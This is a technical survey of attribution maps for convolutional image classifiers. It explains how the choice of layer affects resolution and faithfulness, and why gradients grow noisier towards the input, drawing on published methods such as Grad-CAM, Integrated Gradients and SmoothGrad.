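# Resolution and faithfulness of attribution maps from shallow and deep network layers

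## Attribution maps and the choice of layer

An attribution map is a grid of scores for how much each part of an input contributed to a chosen output of a neural network. In image classification, the output is usually the score of one class, and software overlays the map on the photograph, with the strongest colour on the regions that raised the score most. People use these maps to check whether a classifier relied on the object or on something that often appears beside it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes an X-ray classifier whose training images of tumours all have a small cross at the bottom. The classifier learns to rely on the cross, so a correct map highlights it, even if that looks wrong to a radiologist.

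An attribution map can score the pixels of the image or the output of any layer between the pixels and the final answer, and this choice changes the map a great deal. Maps from deep layers, those near the output, are coarse and smooth and usually highlight the object. Maps from shallow layers, those near the input, are finer and account for more of the network's computation, but they often contain noise, meaning rapid changes of score or sign between neighbouring positions that match no visible structure. Researchers call a map faithful when it reflects what the model used, but they disagree about whether deep or shallow maps are more faithful, largely because they test faithfulness in different ways.

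### From 224 pixels to 7 cells

Most attribution maps in this literature come from convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters, often 3 × 3, across its input. Each filter produces a two-dimensional grid of responses called a feature map. A layer with 64 filters therefore has 64 feature maps, one per channel, and the next layer applies its own filters to all of them at once. At a few points in the network, the filters' step length, or stride, is two positions instead of one, which halves the height and width of the grid.

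ResNet-18, a small version of a widely tested 2015 architecture, is typical. For an image 224 pixels on a side, the layer table in *MixSKD* (2022), a paper on training image classifiers, lists grids of 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 positions a side, while the number of channels rises from 64 to 512. The network then averages each 7 × 7 feature map to a single number (global average pooling), and a final fully connected layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of those 512 averages. According to Domeniconi and colleagues, the 56 × 56 grids capture simple visual elements such as edges, and the deep grids capture features that correspond to the classes.

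One position in a feature map is a cell, and a map computed at a layer can give each cell one score and nothing finer. How much of the photograph stands behind a cell is a separate matter. The region of the image that can affect a cell is its receptive field, and *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its size by working backwards from the cell. If $r_l$ is the width of the field measured in positions of layer $l$, and that layer has filter width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$, then

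$$r_{l-1} = s_l\, r_l + (k_l - s_l),$$

starting from a width of 1 at the cell itself. ResNet-18 opens with a 7 × 7 convolution of stride 2 and a 3 × 3 pooling step of stride 2. Going back through the pooling gives 2 · 1 + 1 = 3, and going back through the convolution gives 2 · 3 + 5 = 11. A cell at that point depends on a square of 11 × 11 pixels, and its neighbour depends on another such square four pixels further along. Every later 3 × 3 filter widens the field by twice the current spacing between cells, so the fields grow fastest at the deep end. The same rule gives the following figures for the whole network.

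| End of stage | Cells per side | Pixels between neighbouring cells | Receptive field, pixels per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 56 | 4 | 43 |
| Third | 28 | 8 | 99 |
| Fourth | 14 | 16 | 211 |
| Fifth | 7 | 32 | 435 |

The receptive field of a cell in the 7 × 7 grid is wider than the image, so a cell near the middle can depend on every pixel. The overlay, however, colours only a patch about 32 pixels wide at that cell's position.

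The overlay is partly justified because the pixels in a cell's receptive field do not all influence the cell equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, observed that a pixel at the centre of the field reaches the cell along many paths through the network, while a pixel at the edge reaches it along very few. They proved, for simplified networks, that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. The width of that curve grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the effective part becomes a smaller fraction of the field as depth increases. In untrained test networks, they measured the width growing as the 0.56th power of depth, close to the predicted 0.5. They also found that the effective field grows during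 training, so trained networks fit this pattern less neatly. A deep cell therefore reflects mainly the area beneath it, but also some influence from elsewhere that the overlay does not show.

### Cutting the network in two

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, work at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, and they give the cleanest way to think about layers. They divide the full network at the chosen layer into two functions applied one after the other:

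$$f_{\text{full}} = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}}.$$

The chosen layer splits the network into two functions. The first, $f_{\text{pre}}$, maps the image $x$ to the layer's activations $A = f_{\text{pre}}(x)$, and the second, $f_{\text{explain}}$, maps $A$ to the class score. Since $f_{\text{explain}}$ is a network with input $A$, any method that attributes a network's output to its input can attribute the class score to $A$. The method then explains only the layers between the split and the score. If the split is at the pixels, $f_{\text{pre}}$ is the identity and these layers make up the whole network. Moving the split towards the output leaves fewer layers to explain.

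When an attribution map is computed at a given layer, all earlier layers count as preprocessing. A map computed at the last convolutional layer may show that the cell in the third row and fourth column raised the score for "dog", but not which pixels made that cell active.

The main methods all fit this scheme and differ in the arithmetic. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $y$ for the class score, and

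$$G^k_{ij} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

for the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when that one activation changes. At the pixels, $A$ is the image and $k$ runs over its three colour channels. $M_{ij}$ is the score that the map gives to position $(i,j)$.

The simplest map is the **gradient** itself, merged over channels, for example by taking the largest absolute value:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left|G^k_{ij}\right|.$$

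The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a feature, so it can be zero even when the feature matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises in step with its input from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. The output is 0 at an input of 0 and 1 at an input of 2, so the input accounts for the entire difference, but the gradient at 2 is zero because the function is flat there.

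**Input times gradient** weights the sensitivity by how strongly the feature is present:

$$M_{ij} = \sum_k A^k_{ij}\, G^k_{ij}.$$

For a linear model, the gradient times the input is the coefficient times the variable's value, which statisticians read as the variable's contribution. Multiplying by the input doesn't help where the model's response curve is flat, because the gradient is zero there and so is the product.

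**Integrated Gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with the flat curve by adding up gradients along the way from a neutral baseline $B$ to the actual input:

$$M_{ij} = \sum_k \left(A^k_{ij} - B^k_{ij}\right) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y\big(B + t(A-B)\big)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, dt.$$

For photographs, the baseline is commonly a black image, and in practice 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral. In the example above, the first half of the path has slope 1 and the second half slope 0, so the method returns 2 · ½ = 1, the full change. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline, a property that the three researchers call completeness. Completeness also holds at a deeper layer, and the total is the same if the baseline there is the activation pattern that a black image produces.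 Since the total is the same whether the scores cover 50,176 pixel positions or 49 cells, completeness is no reason to prefer one depth over another.

**Grad-CAM**, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first averages the gradient of each channel over all $N$ cells, which gives one weight per channel, and then adds up the weighted feature maps:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} G^k_{ij}, \qquad M_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

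ReLU sets negative values to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains.

**HiResCAM** leaves out the averaging. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply gradient and activation cell by cell:

$$M_{ij} = \sum_k G^k_{ij}\, A^k_{ij}.$$

This is the formula for input times gradient over again. The two names go with different habits about where to cut.

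Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients can credit a cell that lowered the class score. Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has one channel and two cells, with activations 2 and 1, and the class score is 3 times the first activation minus the second, which makes 5. HiResCAM gives the cells 6 and −1, the exact terms of that sum. Grad-CAM averages the gradients 3 and −1 to 1 and gives the cells 2 and 1, so it credits the second cell even though that cell lowered the score by 1. Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM reproduces the terms of the score for any network that ends in a single fully connected layer, provided the map is computed at the last convolutional layer. In networks with global average pooling just before the fully connected layer, such as ResNet, every cell of a channel has the same gradient at that layer, so averaging changes nothing. The two maps are therefore identical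 there once negative scores are set to zero in both, and they can differ only at earlier layers.

**LayerCAM** also weights each cell separately, and discards negative gradients before the multiplication. In the notation above, the formula that *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022) gives for it is

$$M_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \text{ReLU}\big(G^k_{ij}\big)\, A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

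Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, designed it to give usable maps at many layers, from coarse to fine, which they then merge.

**Occlusion** needs no gradient. It blanks out a patch $P$ of the input and records how far the score falls:

$$M(P) = y(A) - y(A \text{ with } P \text{ blanked}).$$

The patch then moves, and the procedure repeats until the whole grid has been covered. Rao and colleagues used patches of 16 × 16 pixels in steps of 8 at the input, and patches of 5 × 5 cells in steps of 2 at the middle and last layers. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, the input setting gives 27 × 27 positions and so requires 729 runs of the network, whereas a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass.

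Researchers usually compute gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards by special rules, at the input pixels. They usually compute Grad-CAM and HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose that layer for Grad-CAM because they expected it to offer the best compromise between class-level meaning and spatial detail, and they reported that Grad-CAM separated classes much less well at shallower layers. Rao and colleagues rightly complained about comparing methods at different layers. Grad-CAM at its usual layer explains only a fraction of the network, which is a much easier task than explaining the whole network, as Integrated Gradients does at the pixels.

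### Enlarging the map

A 7 × 7 map has to grow to 224 × 224 before anyone can lay it over the photograph. The usual tool is bilinear interpolation. Software places each score at the centre of its cell and fills in the pixels between by weighted averages. For a pixel that lies a fraction $u$ of the way across and $v$ of the way down between four neighbouring centres with scores $a$, $b$ (top) and $c$, $d$ (bottom), the value is

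$$(1-u)(1-v)\,a + u(1-v)\,b + (1-u)v\,c + uv\,d.$$

Enlarged maps look smooth because interpolation fills them in with averages of neighboring values. This also happens with other kinds of attribution. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which traces predictions back to training images, reports smoother maps at deeper layers and explains this by the enlargement of smaller grids. A soft, rounded blob on a dog's head is therefore weak evidence that the network used a region of that shape.

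Enlarging a map averages neighbouring cell values, and an average can't exceed the largest of them, so the highest point of the enlarged map always lies at the centre of a cell. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) apply this to small objects in *SVD-Fusion CAM*. An object that covers a fraction $\rho$ of the image occupies about $\rho N$ cells of a layer with $N$ cells. One that covers 2% of the image, a square of roughly 32 pixels, gets one cell of a 7 × 7 grid, four cells of a 14 × 14 grid and 63 of a 56 × 56 grid. If the object is narrower than a cell, it can fall between two centres, and then no method can put the peak on it. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a deep layer alone becomes unreliable when the object occupies fewer than about four cells, two in each direction. This threshold is generous, since a stretch one cell long already contains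 a centre.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) presents attribution maps for a sign language classifier on a 14 × 14 grid, where each cell represents 16 × 16 pixels. The maps show the part of the hand that matters but cannot separate adjacent fingers.

### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Calling one attribution map better than another can mean several things, and the depth of the layer used to compute the map affects each of them differently.

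Resolution is the number of cells in the map before enlargement. A 7 × 7 grid has 49 cells, and a 56 × 56 grid has 3,136. Resolution limits how much detail the map can show but does not affect whether the scores are right. Computing a map at the pixels does not guarantee fine detail. Occlusion, for example, is computed at the pixels but lacks fine detail because it uses 16-pixel patches.

The size of the explained part depends only on where the cut falls. In convolutional networks it tends to rise and fall with resolution, so the two get confused, but it can change while the resolution stays the same, because grids shrink only at the few layers with stride 2. ResNet-18, for example, has four consecutive convolutional layers with 7 × 7 outputs. Moving the cut from the last of them back to the first adds three layers to the explained part and leaves the map at 7 × 7.

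Localisation is how much of a map falls on the object that a human annotator has outlined. It is popular because outlines are easy to obtain, but it is a good proxy for faithfulness only if the model relied on the object alone, and models often use context. Sundararajan and colleagues had an image of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients also marked the leaf, quite possibly because the leaf contributed to the prediction. A localisation score would count those pixels as errors. Conversely, a method that always favoured the middle of the picture would localise well on photographs with the object in the middle, whatever the network had done. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on maps of the Grad-CAM type, therefore defines faithfulness by importance to the model's output and localisation by agreement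 with annotations.

Class sensitivity is how much the map changes when it is computed for a different class. Selvaraju and colleagues illustrated it with a photograph of a cat and a dog. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that suppresses negative signals during the backward pass, produced almost the same picture for both animals, with fine detail in whiskers and fur. Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for the cat class and the dog for the dog class. The researchers also showed 43 online workers maps for images with two annotated classes and asked which class each map was for. The workers answered correctly 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation and 61% of the time when it was multiplied by the Grad-CAM map. Maps from shallow layers do not necessarily have low class sensitivity, though. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) visualises class-specific features at intermediate layers as well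 as at the last, and argues that gradients cause the noise in other methods' intermediate-layer maps.

An attribution map is robust if it changes little when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. A user who gets different explanations for two indistinguishable photographs has reason to distrust both. But robustness alone is easy to achieve, since a map that never changes is perfectly robust and explains nothing. For this reason, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which develops maps with guaranteed stability, separately reports the share of pixels with a guarantee, the localisation and the result of a pixel-removal test.

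### Two versions of the trade-off

Faithfulness is not on that list because researchers use the word for several tests, and whether shallow or deep layers give more faithful maps depends on the test.

Those who favour deep maps usually rely on tests that hide the regions a map marks and measure how far the class score falls. In the pixel-removal test of *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, run on ResNet-18, removing the top-ranked pixels of final-layer maps changed the prediction at the first step for most methods, a stronger effect than with maps computed at the input. Some of those final-layer maps still localised poorly. Draelos and Carin support deep maps in a different way, by proving that the cell scores are the actual terms of the class score. The proof holds at the last convolutional layer because the part of the network being explained there is a single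 linear step, which is also why the explanation covers so little of the network. If the explanation started even later, after global average pooling, its 512 scores would account for the output perfectly but contain no spatial information.

Shallow maps are more faithful than deep ones if faithfulness means accounting for what the whole network computes. *FAME* (2026) follows gradients back to the pixels and claims that its finer maps capture patterns of model sensitivity that Grad-CAM and related methods miss. Sensitivity is a real property of a classifier, and a map that stops at a 7 × 7 grid cannot show it pixel by pixel. But the extra detail may not tell a user why the classifier chose its answer, as the flat curve showed.

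Selvaraju and colleagues were the first in this group of papers to describe a trade-off. They defined faithfulness as the ability to accurately explain the function the model has learned, and argued that more faithful visualisations are typically less interpretable. At the extreme, a fully faithful explanation would be a complete description of the model. If so, we would expect fine, full-depth maps to be more faithful but harder to read.

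"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" reports rank correlations between attribution maps and occlusion maps over 2,510 images from the PASCAL 2007 collection of everyday photographs. Grad-CAM reached 0.254 and Guided Backpropagation 0.168, so the coarse map, which also distinguished classes better, was more faithful by this test. The result calls for some caution because none of the correlations is high, and a reference made by hiding patches cannot measure the accuracy of detail finer than a patch. However, coarseness alone does not explain the ranking, because the product of the two maps, which is as fine as the pixels, scored 0.261.

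Rao and colleagues later framed the matter as a potential trade-off between how much of the network a map explains and how well it localises. They reserve the word "faithfulness" for a stricter test, in which they disconnect parts of an image from the output and check whether a method still gives those parts credit. Their version is the more useful of the two because both of its terms can be measured. One can keep the method fixed, move the cut layer by layer, and measure how the localisation score changes. Their version also makes the conflict over faithfulness less of a contradiction, since a last-layer map can describe the last layer exactly but the network poorly, and a pixel map can cover the entire network with scores too erratic to use.

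Domeniconi and colleagues describe a tension between class-level meaning, which deep layers supply, and spatial precision, which shallow layers supply along with more noise. Eshghi and colleagues warn that methods for producing sharper maps can amplify noise when they are only weakly tied to the class. If explaining more layers unavoidably added noise, the choice of depth would be a matter of taste and purpose. But a better method might remove some of the noise if it comes from how gradients behave as they propagate back through the network.

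## Why gradients become noisier towards the input

Software computes gradients backwards, from the class score towards the pixels. If layer $l$ multiplies the previous layer's activations by weights $W_l$ and then applies ReLU, the gradient one layer closer to the input is

$$G_{l-1} = W_l^{\top} D_l\, G_l,$$

where $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron whose output is positive and a 0 for every other neuron. Each ReLU works as a gate on the way back. It passes the gradient unchanged if the neuron was active and blocks it otherwise. Moving the cut one layer towards the input adds one more multiplication and one more set of gates. Researchers have proposed several ways in which these steps could turn a smooth gradient into a noisy one. The proposals are compatible with each other, but the evidence for them is uneven.

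### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how similar a network's gradients are at two different inputs. They began with a toy network that maps one number to another, with 200 neurons in each hidden layer, and plotted the slope of its output at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually with the input. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the slope at one input did not help predict the slope at the next.

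The proof counts paths. The gradient at a neuron is a sum over all paths from that neuron to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights if every neuron along it is active. In an untrained network the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, so different paths are uncorrelated, and the gradients at two inputs can correlate only through paths that are active for both. Suppose half of the $N$ neurons in a layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. With the usual starting variance of $2/N$ per weight, each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by $\frac{N}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{N} = 1$ and the covariance of the two gradients by $\frac{N}{4}\cdot\frac{2}{N} = \frac{1}{2}$. The correlation is therefore $1/2^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers between the neuron and the output, which is the size of the explained part.

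The correlation between gradients decays more slowly in residual networks such as ResNet, because each block's input is added to its output and the gradient can bypass the block's weights. In the simplest case, this adds 1 to the factors by which the variance and covariance change at each layer, so the variance doubles, the covariance grows by a factor of 3/2, and the correlation falls to 3/4 of its previous value. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard mean and spread, slows the decay to roughly $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $\beta$ scales how much each layer adds to the sum.

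| Untrained network | Correlation after $L$ layers | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $1/2^L$ | 0.001 |
| Residual, without batch normalisation | $(3/4)^L$ | 0.056 |
| Residual, with batch normalisation and $\beta = 1$ | about $1/\sqrt{L}$ | 0.32 |

The ResNets in most attribution papers use batch normalisation, so the mildest row applies to them. The proof covers only fully connected networks, but Balduzzi and colleagues also tested convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on small photographs from CIFAR-10. The gradients for a batch of 256 images quickly lost their common structure in deep plain networks but kept much of it in residual ones.

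It is less clear how much of this carries over to attribution maps. The analysis assumes untrained weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. It also assumes that a quarter of the neurons are active for both inputs, which suits two unrelated images, but two nearly identical photographs share most of their active neurons. If 95% of the neurons active for one are also active for the other, the same calculation multiplies the correlation by 0.95 at each layer, so it falls to 0.60 after ten layers and 0.08 after fifty.

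The theorem also doesn't directly explain the noise people see in a map, because it compares one neuron's gradients at two inputs, while the noise is a difference between neighbouring pixels of one image. Convolution applies the same filters everywhere, so matching paths from two neighbouring pixels carry the same weights and differ only in which gates are open. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that neighbouring pixels' gradients lose their correlation with depth in much the same way.

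The evidence for this is weaker in trained networks. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained small convolutional networks of several depths on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection. The amount of fine variation in the input gradients hardly changed with depth, and skip connections affected it only slightly. The study compared whole networks, not layers within one network, so it does not rule out that noise builds up as gradients pass back through the layers. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) still cites the 2017 result as a reason why attribution maps are noisy, without mentioning that it concerns untrained networks.

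### Max pooling and strides

A max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in each small window and discards the others. During backpropagation, it sends the whole gradient to the position that held the largest value. If a 2 × 2 window receives a gradient of 4, that position gets 4 and the other three get 0, whereas average pooling would give each position 1. Across the whole grid, max pooling therefore produces isolated spikes instead of the smooth surface that average pooling would produce.

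Convolutions with a stride of 2 have a related effect. When a 3 × 3 filter moves two positions at a time, some positions lie under one window, some under two and some under four. The gradient at each position is the sum over the windows that cover it, so it tends to be stronger where more windows overlap. This creates a regular checkerboard pattern unrelated to the photograph.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured these effects with the Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into waves from coarse to fine. They averaged the spectra of gradient maps over 1,000 images and fitted a straight line to the waves' strength against their frequency. The line slopes steeply downward for a smooth map and is flatter for a map with more fine variation. As they followed the gradient back through ResNet50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, the line flattened abruptly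 at each step where the network shrinks its grids and changed little in between.

These jumps are weak evidence by themselves because the grid also changes size at those steps, and Muzellec and colleagues warn that slopes from grids of different sizes are not comparable. Their comparison between networks is better evidence. When they replaced max pooling and strided convolutions with average pooling, the gradients contained much less fine variation at the same layers. An untrained ResNet50 had nearly the same profile as the trained one, which suggests that the architecture is the source. In VGG16, an older network without skip connections, max pooling with a stride of 1 added less fine variation than max pooling with a stride of 2, while a stride of 4 added about as much as a stride of 2.

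In VGG16, the convolutions smoothed the gradient on its way back towards the input, and the noise came in at the pooling layers. This fits poorly with shattering, which should happen fastest in plain networks like VGG16. If this pattern holds generally, noise depends less on the number of layers in the explained part than on how many of them are pooling or strided layers. Moving the cut back through ResNet-18's four 7 × 7 layers would then add little noise.

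If the fine variation is an artefact, removing it should do no harm. Muzellec and colleagues first tested this by using the gradient to predict how the network's output would change under small changes to the image. Predictions from a gradient without its high frequencies were almost as accurate as those from the full gradient, and far more accurate than those from a shuffled gradient or from none. They then scored the maps with a pixel-removal test. Deletion removes pixels from the image in order of their score, and insertion adds them to a blank image in the same order. A good map makes the class probability fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so the final score is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

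On ResNet50, filtering raised the score from 0.18 to 0.28 for the plain gradient, from 0.20 to 0.26 for input times gradient and from 0.24 to 0.31 for Integrated Gradients. Grad-CAM, which uses the last layer, scored 0.31 without a filter, so filtered Integrated Gradients matched it on this test while accounting for the entire network. ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, also benefited from filtering. A vision transformer, which has no pooling layers, benefited less, as expected from the pooling explanation.

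Muzellec and colleagues chose each filter's strength to maximise this same score, though on a separate set of images, so the reported gain is somewhat inflated. Scores on a second metric, which favours high-frequency maps, barely changed. The filter also removes much of the detail that makes pixel maps attractive. For input times gradient on ResNet50, the best setting kept only frequencies up to about 10 cycles across the image, which a grid of roughly 20 cells a side can represent. That is close to the resolution of an intermediate layer.

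### Irrelevant features

Pooling cannot be the only cause, because the same architecture can have clean or noisy gradients depending on how it was trained. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause in the forward pass. A ReLU passes any positive signal, whether or not it matters to the class. If a patch of grass activates some neurons in every layer, the ReLUs on those paths let the gradient back through, so the gradient at the grass is not zero even if the grass hardly affects the answer.

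There were two older, competing explanations. One was that gradients fluctuate because ReLU and max pooling put kinks in the network's function. The other was that important features have small gradients because the response has flattened, as in the earlier step-shaped example. This could explain why an object looks faint, but not why the background looks bright. Kim and colleagues objected that nobody had rigorously tested either explanation, although several methods were based on them.

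Their main experiment replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels. The patch carried no information about the class, and a network trained on these images was about as accurate as one trained on the originals. Its gradient maps still gave the patch clearly non-zero scores. SmoothGrad, which addresses the kinks, and Integrated Gradients, which addresses flatness, did the same. DeepLIFT, another method designed for flat responses, gave the patch low scores. These results are only indirect evidence against the older explanations, because a method can fail even if the theory behind it is right. They are stronger evidence against the idea that every bright pixel in a noisy map was important to the decision.

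The patch kept its gradient because it was identical in all images in the version of the experiment that compared methods. Pixels that never vary during training cannot cause errors, so nothing in training pushed the network to become less sensitive to them. Changing those pixels afterwards might well have changed the class score. The gradient was therefore probably an accurate measure of the network's sensitivity but useless for explaining how the network told cats from ships.

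Kim and colleagues then examined whether networks filter out the background. For 100 images with outlined objects, they blanked activations inside or outside the object at intermediate layers. Blanking the object reduced the correct class's lead over the next-highest class far more than blanking the background did. Yet background features seemed to persist from layer to layer about as often as object features. This last finding is the weakest part of their argument, because they judged it by looking at feature maps and left the counting to future work.

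They also followed the gradient back through Inception V4, a large ImageNet classifier. Irrelevant regions had relatively small gradients at the deeper layers and much larger ones near the input. Kim and colleagues attribute this to repeated multiplication, which lets a small unwanted signal grow at every step. Their remedy, Rectified Gradient, stops the growth by closing more gates. Where ordinary backpropagation lets the gradient $R_i$ through if the activation $a_i$ is positive, Rectified Gradient requires

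$$a_i R_i > \tau,$$

with a threshold $\tau$ that keeps only the highest products in each layer. Take a score of $a_1 + 10a_2 - 100a_3 + 1000a_4$ with activations 3, 2, 1 and 0. The fourth unit has the largest gradient but is absent, and the third lowers the score. The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so a strict threshold keeps only the second unit.

Rectified Gradient produced maps with very little background. To test whether the maps also found the right pixels, Kim and colleagues removed pixels from CIFAR-10 images according to each method's ranking and retrained the network on what was left. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels, average accuracy was 0.539 for Rectified Gradient, 0.557 for the plain gradient and 0.556 for a random order; lower accuracy here means a better ranking. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels, the accuracy losses were 0.338, 0.446 and 0.444, respectively.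 The first difference is small, but the second suggests that Rectified Gradient is good at finding pixels the network does not need. The plain gradient did no better than the random order in either test.

Adversarial training offers a more direct look at the role of learning. It trains a network on images altered to mislead it, usually with a limit $\varepsilon$ on the change to each pixel. For a linear classifier with weights $w_i$, such an attack can shift the score by at most

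$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|,$$

so resisting it means keeping the sum of absolute slopes small. Penalties of this kind tend to push many slopes to zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the argument to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They proved that a close relative of adversarial training leads, with enough data and neurons, to an optimal classifier that also keeps these slopes small. Their pictures from ResNet50 fit the theory, with noisy maps after ordinary training and sparse ones after adversarial training.

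The two ResNet50s had the same pooling layers and strides, so the architecture alone cannot explain how much noise reaches the pixels. A plausible explanation is that pooling and strides make the gradient noisier as it passes back through them, while ordinary training leaves a good deal of gradient in places that don't matter.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

Whatever its source, noise shrinks when one averages over it. Suppose the noise in each of $n$ neighbouring cells has standard deviation $s$, and the noise in any two of them has correlation $r$. The variance of their mean is

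$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[n s^2 + n(n-1)\, r s^2\Big] = s^2\left[\frac{1-r}{n} + r\right].$$

Averaging a 56 × 56 map in blocks of 8 × 8 gives a 7 × 7 map in which each cell is the mean of 64 original cells. If the noise is independent between cells ($r = 0$), the variance falls to $s^2/64$ and the noise becomes eight times smaller. With a correlation of just 0.1, the variance is $0.114\,s^2$, so the noise shrinks only threefold, and even an infinitely large block would leave about a third of it.

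Averaging loses the position of the evidence within each block, so we can't tell whether it came from the left or the right edge of an area 32 pixels wide in the photograph. Smoothing a finished map with a Gaussian filter works the same way, but averages over areas with soft edges instead of blocks.

The spikes from max pooling are unusually easy to remove. The four entries in a 2 × 2 window always add up to the same total, so if each position is equally likely to hold the maximum, the correlation between any two entries is −1/3. With $n = 4$, the formula then gives a variance of exactly zero for their average. Averaging over the window gives the same result as average pooling, which may partly explain why filtering worked so well on ResNet50.

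Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found a way to average without merging neighbouring pixels. SmoothGrad makes $n$ copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a gradient map $M$ for every copy and takes the mean:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

To motivate their method, Smilkov and colleagues moved gradually from one image to another that looked identical and tracked the gradient at a single pixel. The gradient fluctuated strongly, even though the network classified every image on the path correctly. They concluded that the gradient at one exact point is less informative than a local average. Judged by eye, averaging over noisy copies of the image worked best on ImageNet photographs when the noise was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 copies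 brought little visible improvement.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, describes SmoothGrad as computing, in the limit of many noisy copies of the image, the exact gradient of the network's average score over those copies, rather than of its score on the original image. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports an analysis by Seo and colleagues, which concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. That conclusion is hard to accept in the limit, because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average. With few copies, random error remains.

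SmoothGrad averages out the spikes from max-pooling because random noise in the input can change which position in a pooling window holds the maximum. However, averaging more copies doesn't remove a checkerboard caused by the stride, since it stays in the same place in every copy. This would explain why the low-pass filter of Muzellec and colleagues helped SmoothGrad even more than the plain gradient, raising SmoothGrad's insertion-minus-deletion score from 0.23 to 0.37.

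The noise level also has to be chosen carefully. In *AdaptGrad*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) trace some of the remaining noise to noisy copies whose pixel values fall outside the valid range, which happens more often when the user sets the level too high by hand. In *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) compute the expected effect of the noise at each non-linear step instead of sampling many copies, and report a speed-up of more than a hundredfold over SmoothGrad.

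### Exact slopes and poor explanations

It is tempting to call a noisy map unfaithful and a smooth one faithful. But the input gradient is the exact slope of the class score at that image, and the noise is part of the slope. A function of one variable shows how a true slope can still mislead:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x).$$

The function never strays more than 0.01 from the straight line $x$, but its slope, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, swings between −9 and 11. Someone who looked at the slope at one point could conclude that raising $x$ lowers the output steeply, which may be true for a step of a thousandth. Over any step large enough to matter, the average slope is about 1. SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.01 would return almost exactly 1.

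Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the noise in real maps is of this harmless kind or faithfully reflects how networks decide, and they called their explanation a conjecture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still described the matter as uncertain in 2025. Mehrpanah and colleagues come closest to defending the noise, arguing that it reflects a network's reliance on fine detail. They show mathematically that sharp changes in the network's function appear as fine variation in its gradient maps.

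Their mathematics supports interpreting the noise as sensitivity better than it supports interpreting it as reliance. Muzellec and colleagues found almost the same noise profile in an untrained ResNet50, which has no learned decision rule for the noise to reflect. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) shows that gradients can also reflect images other than the one being explained. Its BlockMNIST images consist of blocks, and the position of the block with the useful signal varies between images. After standard training, networks had large gradients at blocks that were empty in the current image because other images in the dataset had their signal there. These gradients correctly indicate that a signal in that block would matter, but they mislead a user who wants to know why the network classified this particular image as it did. The effect does not require depth,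 since it appears even in networks with one hidden layer.

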